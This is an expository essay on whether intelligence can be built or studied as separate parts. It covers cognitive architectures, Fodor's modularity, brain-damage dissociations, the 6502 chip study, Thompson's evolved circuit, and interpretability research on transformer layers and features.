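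Rodney had a goal manager, a planner, a central store of beliefs and a part that issued the commands. It was divided by function and had the central model that Brooks wanted to abolish, yet it did everything from sensing to acting for itself. Brooks had presented complete agents and layered activities together, but a builder can evidently make a complete agent without the layers. His argument about interfaces still holds in a weaker form, because Rodney's parts had to fit together however its designers had divided it. If they didn't, UNIX returned an error.

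Etzioni's conclusion was easier to accept than his reasoning, and *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI*, a later discussion from MIT, accepted only the conclusion. The weak point in his reasoning was the claim that perception is peripheral. UNIX returns tidy text that people wrote to be read, so a softbot begins with much of the abstraction already done. Brooks made the same complaint about MYCIN. A builder who wants a robot to pick up a cup will learn very little about how to do that from a softbot.

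Etzioni's claim that a complete agent doesn't need a body has held up well, though. He recounts in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup* that he started the project in response to Brooks, and that in 1997 the internet company Excite bought the business that grew out of it. Today's software agents, which write and run programs for hours at a time, also have no bodies. They are strong evidence against Brooks's view that coping physically with a changing world is a necessary basis for higher intellect.

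His better-founded reason for starting with simple creatures was that evolution took far longer to perfect perception and movement than to add reasoning, so reasoning is probably the easier part. Time is only a rough measure of difficulty, since evolution wasn't directed at either. But the order he predicted looks right so far. Chess programs reached world-champion level decades ago, while Figure's humanoid, by the company's own count, was still failing at many household tasks in September 2026.

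## Are there cognitive functions that cannot be added as separate parts?

Brooks expected reasoning to be fairly easy to add to a machine that could already perceive and move. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought reasoning was the part of the mind nobody knew how to study separately. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) distinguishes *input systems*, which handle perception and the understanding of speech, from *central systems*, which settle what a person believes and decides to do. Fodor held that only the input systems are modules.

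Fodor's modules are stricter than most because they are *encapsulated*, meaning that a module can use only what the senses supply and what it stores itself. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system evidently can't use the measurement. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares this to the way a person blinks when a friend jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they are certain the friend would never touch it. Perception involves far more inference than a blink does, but Fodor thought it was nearly as unaffected by the person's other beliefs. He also thought this was useful, because an animal that sees what it hopes to see is unlikely to survive long.

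### Why belief is different

Suppose a man comes home to a wet kitchen floor and concludes that the washing machine has leaked. Almost anything he knows could bear on this conclusion, such as that the upstairs neighbour mentioned a plumber last week or that the temperature fell below freezing overnight. A module that stored only facts about washing machines could not take either into account. Fodor calls reasoning *isotropic* when it is open to any fact in this way.

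The man also has to judge how well an explanation fits with everything else he believes. A burglar who broke in and mopped the floor would account for the water as well as a leak does. But to accept that explanation, he would have to revise his beliefs about the locked door, the untouched television and how burglars behave, whereas he could accept a leak and revise almost nothing. Fodor called belief *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because an explanation's simplicity or plausibility depends on its relation to the whole set of beliefs.

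An encapsulated system can do neither job, because it never has access to everything the person knows. Fodor therefore concluded that the fixing of belief is not modular, which he found depressing. He wrote that science needs simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole system. This turns the distortion claim into a condition for doing science at all. Fodor thought that perception met this condition but thinking did not, and he judged that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought.

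Critics have attacked both halves of the theory. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reviews evidence that perception is less closed than Fodor supposed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. If a cough covers the first sound of "eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence continues "is on the axle" and "peel" when it continues "is on the orange". Other apparent cases are weaker. People who have thrown a heavy ball at a target judge the target to be farther away than people who have thrown a light one, but the effect disappeared when experimenters told them to report only how far away the target looked.

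Fodor's main support for the claim that belief is global was an analogy with science, in which a finding in botany might in principle constrain a theory in astronomy. But science has had centuries and many thousands of people to make such connections, while one person dealing with a problem such as a wet floor has only an afternoon. The psychologist John Morton joked in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that Fodor credited his own belief system with an integrity that Morton could not find in his. The objection is fair, but Fodor's argument needs only that belief be fairly global, which is hard to deny.

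The argument also leaves open whether the mechanism that forms beliefs can be a separate part. If belief can draw on anything a person knows, then nobody can divide the information into sealed compartments, but an engineer could still install one reasoning component and let it read a memory that all the other components share, roughly as Soar's rules do. Fodor's pessimism doesn't support the success claim either, because he thought the global parts of the mind were hard for everyone and had no holistic programme to recommend.

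### Functions that change how the others run

Transversal functions are harder to add than a reasoner with a shared memory, because they change how the rest of the system works. Thórisson and Nivel argue that any real machine has limited memory and computing power, so it has to allocate both according to its goals, and this allocation affects every process. Learning also has to span the whole system. A learning routine inside a robot's vision module cannot discover that the robot grasps badly right after turning a corner at speed, because finding that pattern requires information about both the wheels and the hand.

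They illustrate a sense of time with a trip to the bank before it closes, to get money for the babysitter. The deadline affects which route to take, how long to search for the keys, and whether to answer the phone. Engineers often give a component a deadline, such as 50 milliseconds to return an answer, but the machine has no information about what the deadline is for. Such a machine couldn't work out that missing the bank's closing time is harmless if the babysitter accepts cheques.

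If a team finishes a hundred modules and then decides that the robot needs a capacity for attention, each module must be able to stop when something urgent happens, save its unfinished work, and resume later or give up. If none of them was built to do this, the team has to modify all hundred. There are also 4,950 pairs of modules that might interfere with each other, compared with 45 in a system of ten. Thórisson and Nivel describe the missing "superglue software" as a program that would join separate skills, manage the changeover between them, learn new combinations, identify unfamiliar things, control attention and keep track of time, and such a program would do most of the system's thinking itself.

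One argument for the prediction that integration will stall is that engineers already find it hard to design and scale computer networks and large desktop applications, which may be several orders of magnitude simpler than a general intelligence. This is rather weak evidence, because people went on to build much larger networks and applications. Engineers also avoid most of the 4,950 possible connections between pairs of a hundred modules by connecting every module to a common memory in the same way, which takes only a hundred links. An ordinary operating system even does something like attention. It divides processor time among independently written programs and can pause any of them without that program's help.

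An operating system doesn't need to understand why a program is running, but a household robot would have to work out which of its unfinished jobs mattered most, and that depends on what the jobs are about. Thórisson and Nivel make a good case that designers should decide early how every part will respond to interruption, change and deadlines. Their case that attention and learning must also be there from the start is weaker, because Soar acquired learning from rewards, and ACT-R acquired perception and movement, long after the rest of each architecture was in use.

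### A system that writes its own parts

Thórisson calls his alternative *constructivist* AI, after the psychological theory that children construct their own understanding through experience. Programmers write a small "seed" of goals and initial knowledge, and the system builds the rest. He developed one such architecture, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), with Nivel and others.

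AERA stores what it learns as many small models, each linking one pattern to another that should follow within a certain time. For example, a model might predict that if an interviewer points at a can and asks what it is, the interviewee will name it within a few seconds. AERA can run this model forwards to predict the answer. It can also run it backwards, so that if its goal is to hear the can's name, it adopts the subgoal of pointing and asking. When something happens that no model predicted, AERA generates new candidate models, and it discards those that keep failing. A scheduler gives most of the available computing time to the models relevant to current goals. Time, learning and attention are therefore built into the way AERA stores and runs its models.

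Nivel, Thórisson and their colleagues reported the main demonstration in 2013 and 2014. An AERA agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling, then took over either role. It learned to use about 100 words in a variety of sentences, to point at things, to understand words such as "it", and to take turns. The team gave it a small set of categories and the speakers' high-level goals, but no grammar. In the longer experiment, S1 observed for about 20 hours.

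The result is good evidence that one learning process can acquire grammar, gesture and conversational timing together, though most research groups would have assigned them to separate modules. It is weaker evidence against modules in general. Other software recognised the words and tracked the speakers' movements, so S1 started with much of perception already done, as Etzioni's softbot did. The team also didn't compare S1 with a modular system on the same interviews, and a conversation about bottles and cans doesn't test whether either approach would stop making progress later.

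### Processes that rescue one another

Ben Goertzel, who helped found the AGI community, has a different explanation of why parts fail alone. His OpenCog design has several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. One process reasons about facts using probabilities, another searches for useful small programs by a form of artificial evolution, and a third directs attention. Each eventually runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill complained about. Goertzel's principle of *cognitive synergy* is that a process that gets stuck should be able to use the others to make progress.

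A robot learning to stack dishes might use a program search that has thousands of procedures to try and no guidance on where to start. Its reasoning process can rule out most of them by inferring that glasses break under heavy pans. At another time, the reasoning process might have too many facts to combine, and the robot can use successful stacking programs to identify which facts have been useful. Within the whole system, each process can handle problems that it could not handle alone.

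Goertzel and his collaborators argued that if most of a system's ability comes from its processes helping one another, the system may show hardly any of that ability when several processes are missing. They offered this as a reason why partial progress towards human-level AI is so hard to measure. The explanation could well be true, but people building a design that will never work would also want to believe it.

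A hypothetical example shows how progress could stay hidden. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. One process alone completes a step 80% of the time, and each additional process prevents half of the remaining failures.

| Processes working together | Success at each step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 1% |
| Two | 90% | 12% |
| Three | 95% | 36% |
| Four | 97.5% | 60% |

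An experimenter who scored only finished jobs would see almost no progress from the first process and might cancel the project. Scores for single steps would reveal that progress before the system was complete, because they start high and improve with every addition.

An experimenter could test synergy with just two processes. Suppose each solves half of a set of problems, independently of which ones the other solves. If they never communicate, together they solve 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). Cognitive synergy predicts a higher score when they can exchange help, for the same total computing time. If every pair of processes scored about 75%, the theory's supporters would have to argue that help begins only when many processes are present. That version of the theory would be untestable until someone had finished the machine, and funders would have no reason to prefer it to any other unfinished design.

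### One mechanism for everything

Pei Wang, another founder of the AGI community, doubts that combining different techniques is the right way to start. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) uses one form of logic and one memory for all its work. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources, and he derives the system's design from that condition.

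NARS attaches two numbers to every belief. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and *confidence* is w/(w + 1) in the usual setting, where w is the amount of evidence. If a washing machine has leaked in three washes out of four, the belief that it leaks has frequency 0.75 and confidence 0.8. After 30 leaks in 40 washes, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is about 0.98, so one dry wash will hardly change the belief. Reasoning, learning and planning are all inferences that create or revise such beliefs. NARS also gives its beliefs and tasks priorities, which determine how often it works on each. These priorities provide attention, so NARS has no separate module for it.

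The design of NARS is one answer to Fodor. Any belief in NARS can in principle be combined with any other that shares a term with it, but the system never tries to consult them all. It follows up a few high-priority beliefs and gives the best answer it has when time runs out. Two contradictory beliefs can stay in memory for a long time until a task brings them together. In that respect, NARS resembles Morton's description of himself more than Fodor's ideal scientist.

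Wang's unified approach requires him to show that the same logic can handle vision and movement, where specialised methods have had most of their success. If NARS needed special mechanisms, each one would make it more like the integrated systems he wanted to improve on.

Joscha Bach's position lies between Goertzel's and Wang's. In a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008 and a book the following year, he urged researchers to build "whole functionalist architectures". He wanted them to work out which functions a mind needs and how these affect one another, then build them all into one autonomous agent. He warned against choosing problems to suit a favourite method and against hoping that intelligence would simply emerge. His own system, MicroPsi, follows a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which thinking serves drives such as hunger, the wish for company and the wish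 to reduce uncertainty.

MicroPsi treats emotions as settings that affect the entire agent. One setting determines how much detail the agent perceives and plans in, and another how strong a rival motive must become before it takes over. In a frightened agent, the settings might favour quick, coarse planning and easy distraction by danger. Emotion here is as transversal as a function can be, and nobody could add it as a box beside vision. Yet all that passes from it to the other parts is a handful of numbers, which is a very simple interface. (Each part still has to be built so that the numbers affect it.)

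A few numbers can provide only limited coordination. Cody and colleagues use the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which holds that a controller with too few different responses cannot keep outcomes steady. If eight equally likely disturbances each need a different response and the controller has only four, at least two outcomes remain possible, which in bits is 3 − 2 = 1. A central setting with four values can't prepare a robot for eight kinds of emergency, so the other parts would have to detect the remaining differences themselves.

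### The case for many specialists

Marvin Minsky, who co-proposed the Dartmouth project, rejected the search for a single principle of intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described intelligence as the work of many simple agents, none intelligent by itself. Bryson's *Modularity and Specialized Learning* describes how these agents are organised into competing agencies. For example, an agency for play competes with one for food, and if play wins, the agencies for blocks and for dolls compete next.

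Even Minsky needed some parts that serve all the others. In his theory, memory belongs to a separate network of agencies that can activate the other agencies and be activated by them. He also proposed a "B brain" that monitors the main brain for problems such as getting stuck in a loop. His society of mind is therefore an argument against a single master mechanism, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without functions that serve all its parts.

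Some evolutionary psychologists made the bolder claim that even reasoning and planning are modular, a view known as *massive modularity*. Its most thorough defender, Peter Carruthers, argued much as Simon did that complex organisms could evolve only if selection could change their parts separately. Critics replied that separate changes are often impossible. For example, an animal's number of lungs can't evolve independently of the rest of its body, because lungs depend on the same developmental machinery as left-right symmetry.

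Carruthers also argued that a mind which consulted everything it knew would never finish thinking, so each part must be cut off from some of the information. The philosopher Richard Samuels answered that a system can have access to all its information without consulting all of it. This reply weakens Fodor's pessimism as much as Carruthers's argument for modules, because it removes one reason for thinking that no computer could reason globally.

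A mind made only of specialised modules also needs some way to combine their results. Carruthers suggested in *Moderately Massive Modularity* that the language module does this. A sentence such as "the toy is left of the blue wall" can join a fact about space to a fact about colour even if different modules supplied them. The proposal keeps the modules but gives the language module a role in nearly all conscious thought, which makes that module look a lot like a transversal function.

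Carruthers's revised theory no longer requires modules to be encapsulated, confined to one subject, or free of shared parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who do well on one kind of high-level mental task tend to do well on others, which suggests a general mechanism. Defenders of modules can answer that the separate modules share components. They may be right, but modules that share components are no longer evidence that researchers can study reasoning about people, for example, without studying other kinds of reasoning.

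Bryson's robots provide more concrete support for specialist modules. She assumes that learning works only when it is tightly focused, almost the reverse of Thórisson and Nivel's demand for system-wide learning. Each of her modules has its own representation and memory. On a robot that found its way around an office, one module kept about half a second of sonar readings to smooth out false echoes. Another stored the locations of collisions for perhaps a few minutes, then deleted them, because the robot's estimate of its own position soon became too inaccurate for them to be useful. A third stored the turns that a person had taught the robot to make at doorways. The robot had no general sense of time, but it could pass through doors barely wider than itself.

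Bryson centralised the choice of what to do next. She argues that a module can often detect when it is able to act, but not when it should. A robot patrolling corridors may come to the same junction twice and need to turn left the first time and right the second. It can't work out which way to turn from what it sees there, so something has to keep a record of where it has been and where it is going. Bryson put that record in a separate module for action selection, which doesn't need information about how the other modules do their work.

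Bryson shares the holists' concern about this sort of coordination. She writes that programming it becomes exponentially harder as the modules become more numerous and complex, and that this is one reason robots like Brooks's stopped improving. She proposes making coordination a specialised module with a well-organised hierarchy of priorities. This worked for an office robot whose division into modules she had planned herself, but that example doesn't show whether the hierarchy would stay manageable in a machine with a thousand skills.

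### Results that would tell against each view

Bryson and the holists could test their disagreement by adding skills to a robot one at a time and recording how much of the old software the team has to change for each one. If the hundredth skill took no more rework than the tenth, Thórisson and Nivel would be wrong about integration. If the rework kept growing until it took up all the team's time, both Bryson's separate coordinator and the common memory would have failed. A similar record for AERA would show whether a system that builds its own parts avoids the problem, since new models can disrupt old ones too.

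Wang's claim would be less plausible if NARS could match specialised systems only after its builders added a special mechanism for each task. Minsky's would be less plausible if one general mechanism, with no specialised parts inside it, performed well across many unrelated tasks. Showing that it had no such parts would take some care, because a network that starts out uniform may develop them as it learns.

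Massive modularity is harder to test in its loosest form, since a theory that allows modules to share parts and information can accommodate most results. To make it testable, its defenders would have to name in advance two abilities that brain damage or training should be able to affect separately. Evidence that ordinary beliefs regularly alter what people see, and not just what they report or attend to, would undermine Fodor's account of perception. A program that weighed any relevant fact and chose sensible explanations for wet floors would refute his pessimism about computers, but he could still say that nobody understood how it worked.

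## What happens when researchers isolate parts of brains, chips and neural networks?

Neuropsychologists, who study what brain injuries do to the mind, often test whether damage can affect two abilities separately. If a stroke leaves someone able to name tools but not animals, the brain may have a separate part for animals. But animals may simply be harder to name, in which case mild damage almost anywhere would affect that ability first. To rule this out, researchers look for a second patient who can name animals but not tools, which should not happen if animals are simply harder. This opposite pattern of losses in two patients is called a *double dissociation*.

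Brain damage can impair knowledge of living things more than knowledge of man-made things or, less often, the reverse. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described several patients who had lost much of their knowledge of living things, including one who could define a briefcase but not a parrot. By 2003 researchers had published at least 125 cases in which damage affected one category more than the other. Some researchers concluded that evolution had given the brain separate modules for the two categories.

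### When damage affects the healthy parts

That conclusion depends on the undamaged parts of the brain working as they did before the injury. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality" assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. She drew on small neural networks that she and her colleagues had deliberately damaged.

For *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) asked volunteers to mark the words in dictionary definitions that described what a thing looks like and the words that described what it does or is for. Definitions of living things had nearly eight visual words for every functional one, while definitions of nonliving things had only 1.4. The researchers then trained a network to link the names, pictures and meanings of ten living and ten nonliving things, without giving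 it a unit that stood for "living". The network represented meanings with 60 visual units and 20 functional ones, and each item used the two kinds in roughly the proportions that the volunteers had found.

Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things, as Farah and McClelland had expected. So a double dissociation between living and nonliving things can occur in a system that has no part dedicated to either.

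The criticism of locality depends more on their finding that damage to the visual units also made the network lose functional knowledge about living things, although every functional unit was intact. The units for an item support one another, and a small number of functional units can't stay active without input from many visual ones.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network can recall a fact only if the fact receives at least 5 points of support. "Gives milk" gets 3 points from the word "cow" and 4 from the cow's visual features. "Drives in nails" gets 3 points from the word "hammer", 2 from the hammer's visual features and 2 from other facts about its use. If an injury removes three-quarters of the visual support, the fact about the cow drops from 7 points to 4 and can no longer be recalled, while the fact about the hammer drops from 7 to 5.5 and still can. Someone who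 assumed locality would wrongly conclude that the injury had destroyed a store of facts about the uses of animals.

Farah and McClelland still divided knowledge into parts, but by kind of information instead of by category, so their result favours one division of the mind over another. Their 20-item network can show only that the explanation is possible. Sixteen years later, researchers still had not agreed on an explanation of these impairments.

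People with *prosopagnosia* cannot recognise faces, but some still show knowledge of them in indirect tests, for instance by learning a face's real name faster than a false one. In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, Farah et al. (1993) explain that psychologists had taken this to mean that the face system was intact but cut off from other systems. Farah and colleagues damaged the visual part of a small face-recognition network and found the same hidden knowledge in three different tasks. They therefore suggested that the patients' face systems are damaged but not destroyed, and that the indirect tests are better at detecting what remains.

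In another example, some patients with damage to one side of the brain respond slowly when something appears on their affected side just after a signal on the other side. Psychologists had inferred that the brain has a separate mechanism for disengaging attention. But if the two sides compete for attention, weakening one side produces the same delay without such a mechanism.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, objected that the argument was not rigorous enough to evaluate and asked exactly how the networks violate the assumption. The question is fair, since the surviving units in these networks follow the same rules as before. They fail only because some of their input is missing, like the isolated pair of quantities in the example about weak links.

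Real injuries also make it hard to tell which part is missing. The usual example of a specialised region is the right fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, but injuries elsewhere can also impair face recognition (prosopagnosia). In *Looking beyond the face area*, Cohen, Soussand and colleagues (2019) found that the injuries that cause prosopagnosia map to a single network of connected regions. They used the network to predict milder deficits in a separate group of patients. Their map of connections came from scans of other people, so it may miss peculiarities of the patients' own brains.

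### People who lose language and still reason

Farah's criticism matters much more for abilities that patients lose than for those they keep. A patient may lose an ability because the injury has disturbed a healthy part of the brain, but a patient who keeps the ability can evidently use it without the damaged part.

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and Rosemary Varley, who studies language disorders, reviewed research on people with *global aphasia* in *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016). People with this condition have almost no ability to understand or produce language, usually after a large stroke in the left half of the brain. Some can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, work out what somebody else is thinking, and find their way around.

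The results for arithmetic are especially clear. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Varley and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. Their grammar was so impaired that they could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". Yet they could do subtraction, in which the order of the numbers matters, and solve problems with brackets, such as 12 − (5 − 3). The brackets put one expression inside another, much as a sentence can contain a clause.

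Alexandra Woolgar, Fedorenko and colleagues (*Fluid Intelligence Is Supported by the Multiple-Demand System Not the Language System*, 2018) studied 80 people with long-standing brain injuries. The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. People with more damage to those regions did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language regions didn't predict those scores, but it did predict how many words people could produce in a fluency test.

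An injured brain can reorganise, so a patient might reason differently from healthy people. Brain scans of healthy people help address this problem. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located the language regions separately in each volunteer, because the regions' exact positions vary and averaging across people blurs them into neighbouring areas. (Newell had complained about the same kind of averaging.) Most of these regions responded strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic, working-memory tasks or music.

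All of these patients learned to reason while they still had language, so language may help to build abilities that later work without it. Many patients also reason poorly. Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported in 2005 that stroke patients with more severe language loss tended to do worse at a card-sorting task that requires working out a hidden rule. But a large stroke usually damages several neighbouring regions, so this correlation doesn't show that reasoning depends on language. A single clear case of reasoning without language is enough to show that language isn't always necessary.

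At least in adults, the findings are evidence against Carruthers's suggestion that the language module combines the results of the other modules. They are much weaker evidence against Fodor's claim about central systems, because the frontal and parietal regions that help with many unrelated tasks could draw on every kind of information, as he thought reasoning must.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

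Nobody has a correct list of the brain's parts against which to check neuroscience methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common ones to a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could reproduce every signal. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to study the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

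Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more mattered to only one or two of the games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not. By the usual logic of double dissociation, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the chip has parts for Donkey Kong and parts for Space Invaders.

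Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as nerve cells in the visual system can be. Yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had any direct role in setting that brightness. Averaging the activity within regions of the chip revealed rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were only by-products of its work. A statistical test of which regions influence which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one. When the researchers summarised all the activity in six patterns, some tracked the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, which are real features of the chip but don't explain how it computes.

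The 6502 is about as easy to decompose as a complex machine can be, since its designers built it from units such as registers and an arithmetic unit, so this result should not count as evidence for holism. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, which was the wrong level, and used entire games as tests. They think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation, such as the same sum, so that each failure concerned a single function. They also accept that removing something large, such as the console's separate graphics chip, might roughly separate the functions.

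"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" calls its own use of neuroscience methods naive and warns against assuming that brains are like processors. The chip has one type of transistor and always behaves the same way, while the brain has hundreds of types of nerve cell and can recover from some injuries. But most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand.

### Cells that were connected to nothing

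Engineers design processors so that the wiring diagram shows how the parts interact. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, produced a circuit without that safeguard. He used a chip with 4,096 small cells that software can reconnect, and let artificial evolution arrange a 10-by-10 square of them. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell responds in nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

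Thompson started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control the cells. He loaded each one onto the real chip and scored it by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best setting passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating the more successful ones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit switched cleanly between the two outputs.

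Thompson froze cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, keeping each cell frozen if the circuit still worked. All but 32 proved unnecessary. But some of those 32 had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit, although the output of that cell's function was not connected to anything.

He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis found that they all lay on or beside the path of important signals and could slightly alter the timing of those signals. It also divided the circuit into three sections and explained two of them well enough to simulate them. The remaining section, which somehow registers how long each pulse of the tone has lasted, worked only on the original kind of chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components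 reproduced it.

The circuit's behaviour also depended on its position on the chip and its temperature. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the best setting's score fell by about 7%, and he needed another 100 generations to recover perfect performance. The original circuit worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C.

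This is unusually good evidence for a strong version of the distortion claim, because an exact copy of the part behaved differently in new surroundings. Thompson points out that engineers avoid this problem by breaking a system into parts they can understand and restricting how those parts interact. Ordinary training imposes few such restrictions inside a neural network. Unlike his circuit, a trained network is a mathematical object whose connections researchers can list in full, so one unit can't influence another through a connection missing from the diagram.

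### Networks that make up for missing parts

Most large language models are *transformers*, which keep a long list of numbers for each piece of text. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier text, and another processes each piece separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word.

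In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer from a language model usually lowered the score for the model's answer by less than the layer itself had contributed. The drop should have been at least as large as that contribution, since later layers might also have relied on the removed layer. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they removed the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

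Part of the recovery occurs because some late layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lower it less when that answer has less support. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the score lost through the removal. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 10 points to the right answer lowers the score by only about 3 points, so the layer would look as important as one that contributes 3 points and has no backup.

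McGrath and colleagues also found that removing a layer changed only a few of the later ones, and they describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled. The compensation is therefore not clear evidence that everything depends on everything else. Their study covers one model and one kind of task, and it does not show whether the backup also replaces information that other layers needed. The cause of the backup is also unclear. Earlier researchers had attributed it to *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages spare capacity, but this model was trained without it.

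Setting a layer's output to zero also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so any failure may reflect only the unfamiliar input. McGrath and colleagues instead replaced the layer's output with outputs it had produced for 15 other prompts. Each replacement is realistic on its own but can add false information. For example, a layer that usually carries the fact that Wagner was a baseball player might now carry a fact about a city. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, distinguish the harm of losing useful information from the harm of inserting misleading information. Their method searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage.

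Layers correct each other even in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 pieces of text. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to work partly against the one before. The average cosine similarity between their contributions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, was about −0.2. If two neighbouring contributions are equally large, this means the later one undoes about a fifth of the earlier one.

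Patrawala and colleagues then changed the size of one layer's contribution to see how the next layer would respond. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes supplied some of what was missing. The opposition was also selective. If the next layer responds to a change Δ by adding λΔ, the total change is (1 + λ)Δ. Among the strongest components of a layer's contribution, they found many with λ near −1, where the next layer cancels the change, and others with λ near 0.5, where it amplifies the change to about one and a half times its original size.

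They suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of an ambiguous item and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that corrections become more frequent as the preceding text gets longer. If they are right, a researcher who studies one layer alone will find many interpretations that the next layer removes. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In one model it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it isn't built into the design.

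### Features, circuits and weights

Layers may simply be the wrong parts to study. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few of them:

activity = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ + error

Each v is a feature and each β is its strength. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in one of the company's Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal strength, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature had an effect inside the whole network. But Patrawala and colleagues suspect that such extreme strengths are necessary partly because the next layer cancels smaller changes. They also note that, in the Anthropic research, a language model rated over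 half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. One would expect roughly this result if some features represented discarded suggestions.

Several results from 2025 cast doubt on whether the features are a network's natural parts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same part of a Llama model, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders scored about as well on common measures of interpretability when applied to a network with random weights as when applied to a trained one. The measures evidently didn't distinguish learned structure from structure present without training, a problem shared by the neuroscience methods used on the chip.

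Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features were useful for detecting harmful requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers using a few features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on all of a layer's activity. The team then gave this research lower priority.

A list of features also leaves out how they work together, much as psychology's list of mental operations left out Newell's control structure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces *circuits*, chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. The Anthropic researchers approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute network that is easier to interpret. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for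 Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much more convincing than removing features and finding that the model no longer answers correctly, because the swap tests a specific prediction in the original model.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. In a companion paper on the method, the substitute for a smaller model chose the same next word as that model only about half the time. The researchers added error terms for each prompt to make up the difference, but nobody has explained those terms.

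Other researchers divide a network's weights instead of its activity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each table of weights into many simpler tables that add up to the original. It looks for a split in which the network needs only a few of the simpler tables to process any one input, and it checks this by removing random amounts of the others and comparing the outputs. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks. Jonas and Kording had asked for this kind of test against a known answer, but passing it on a toy network falls far short of explaining a large model.

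### The case for studying the whole network

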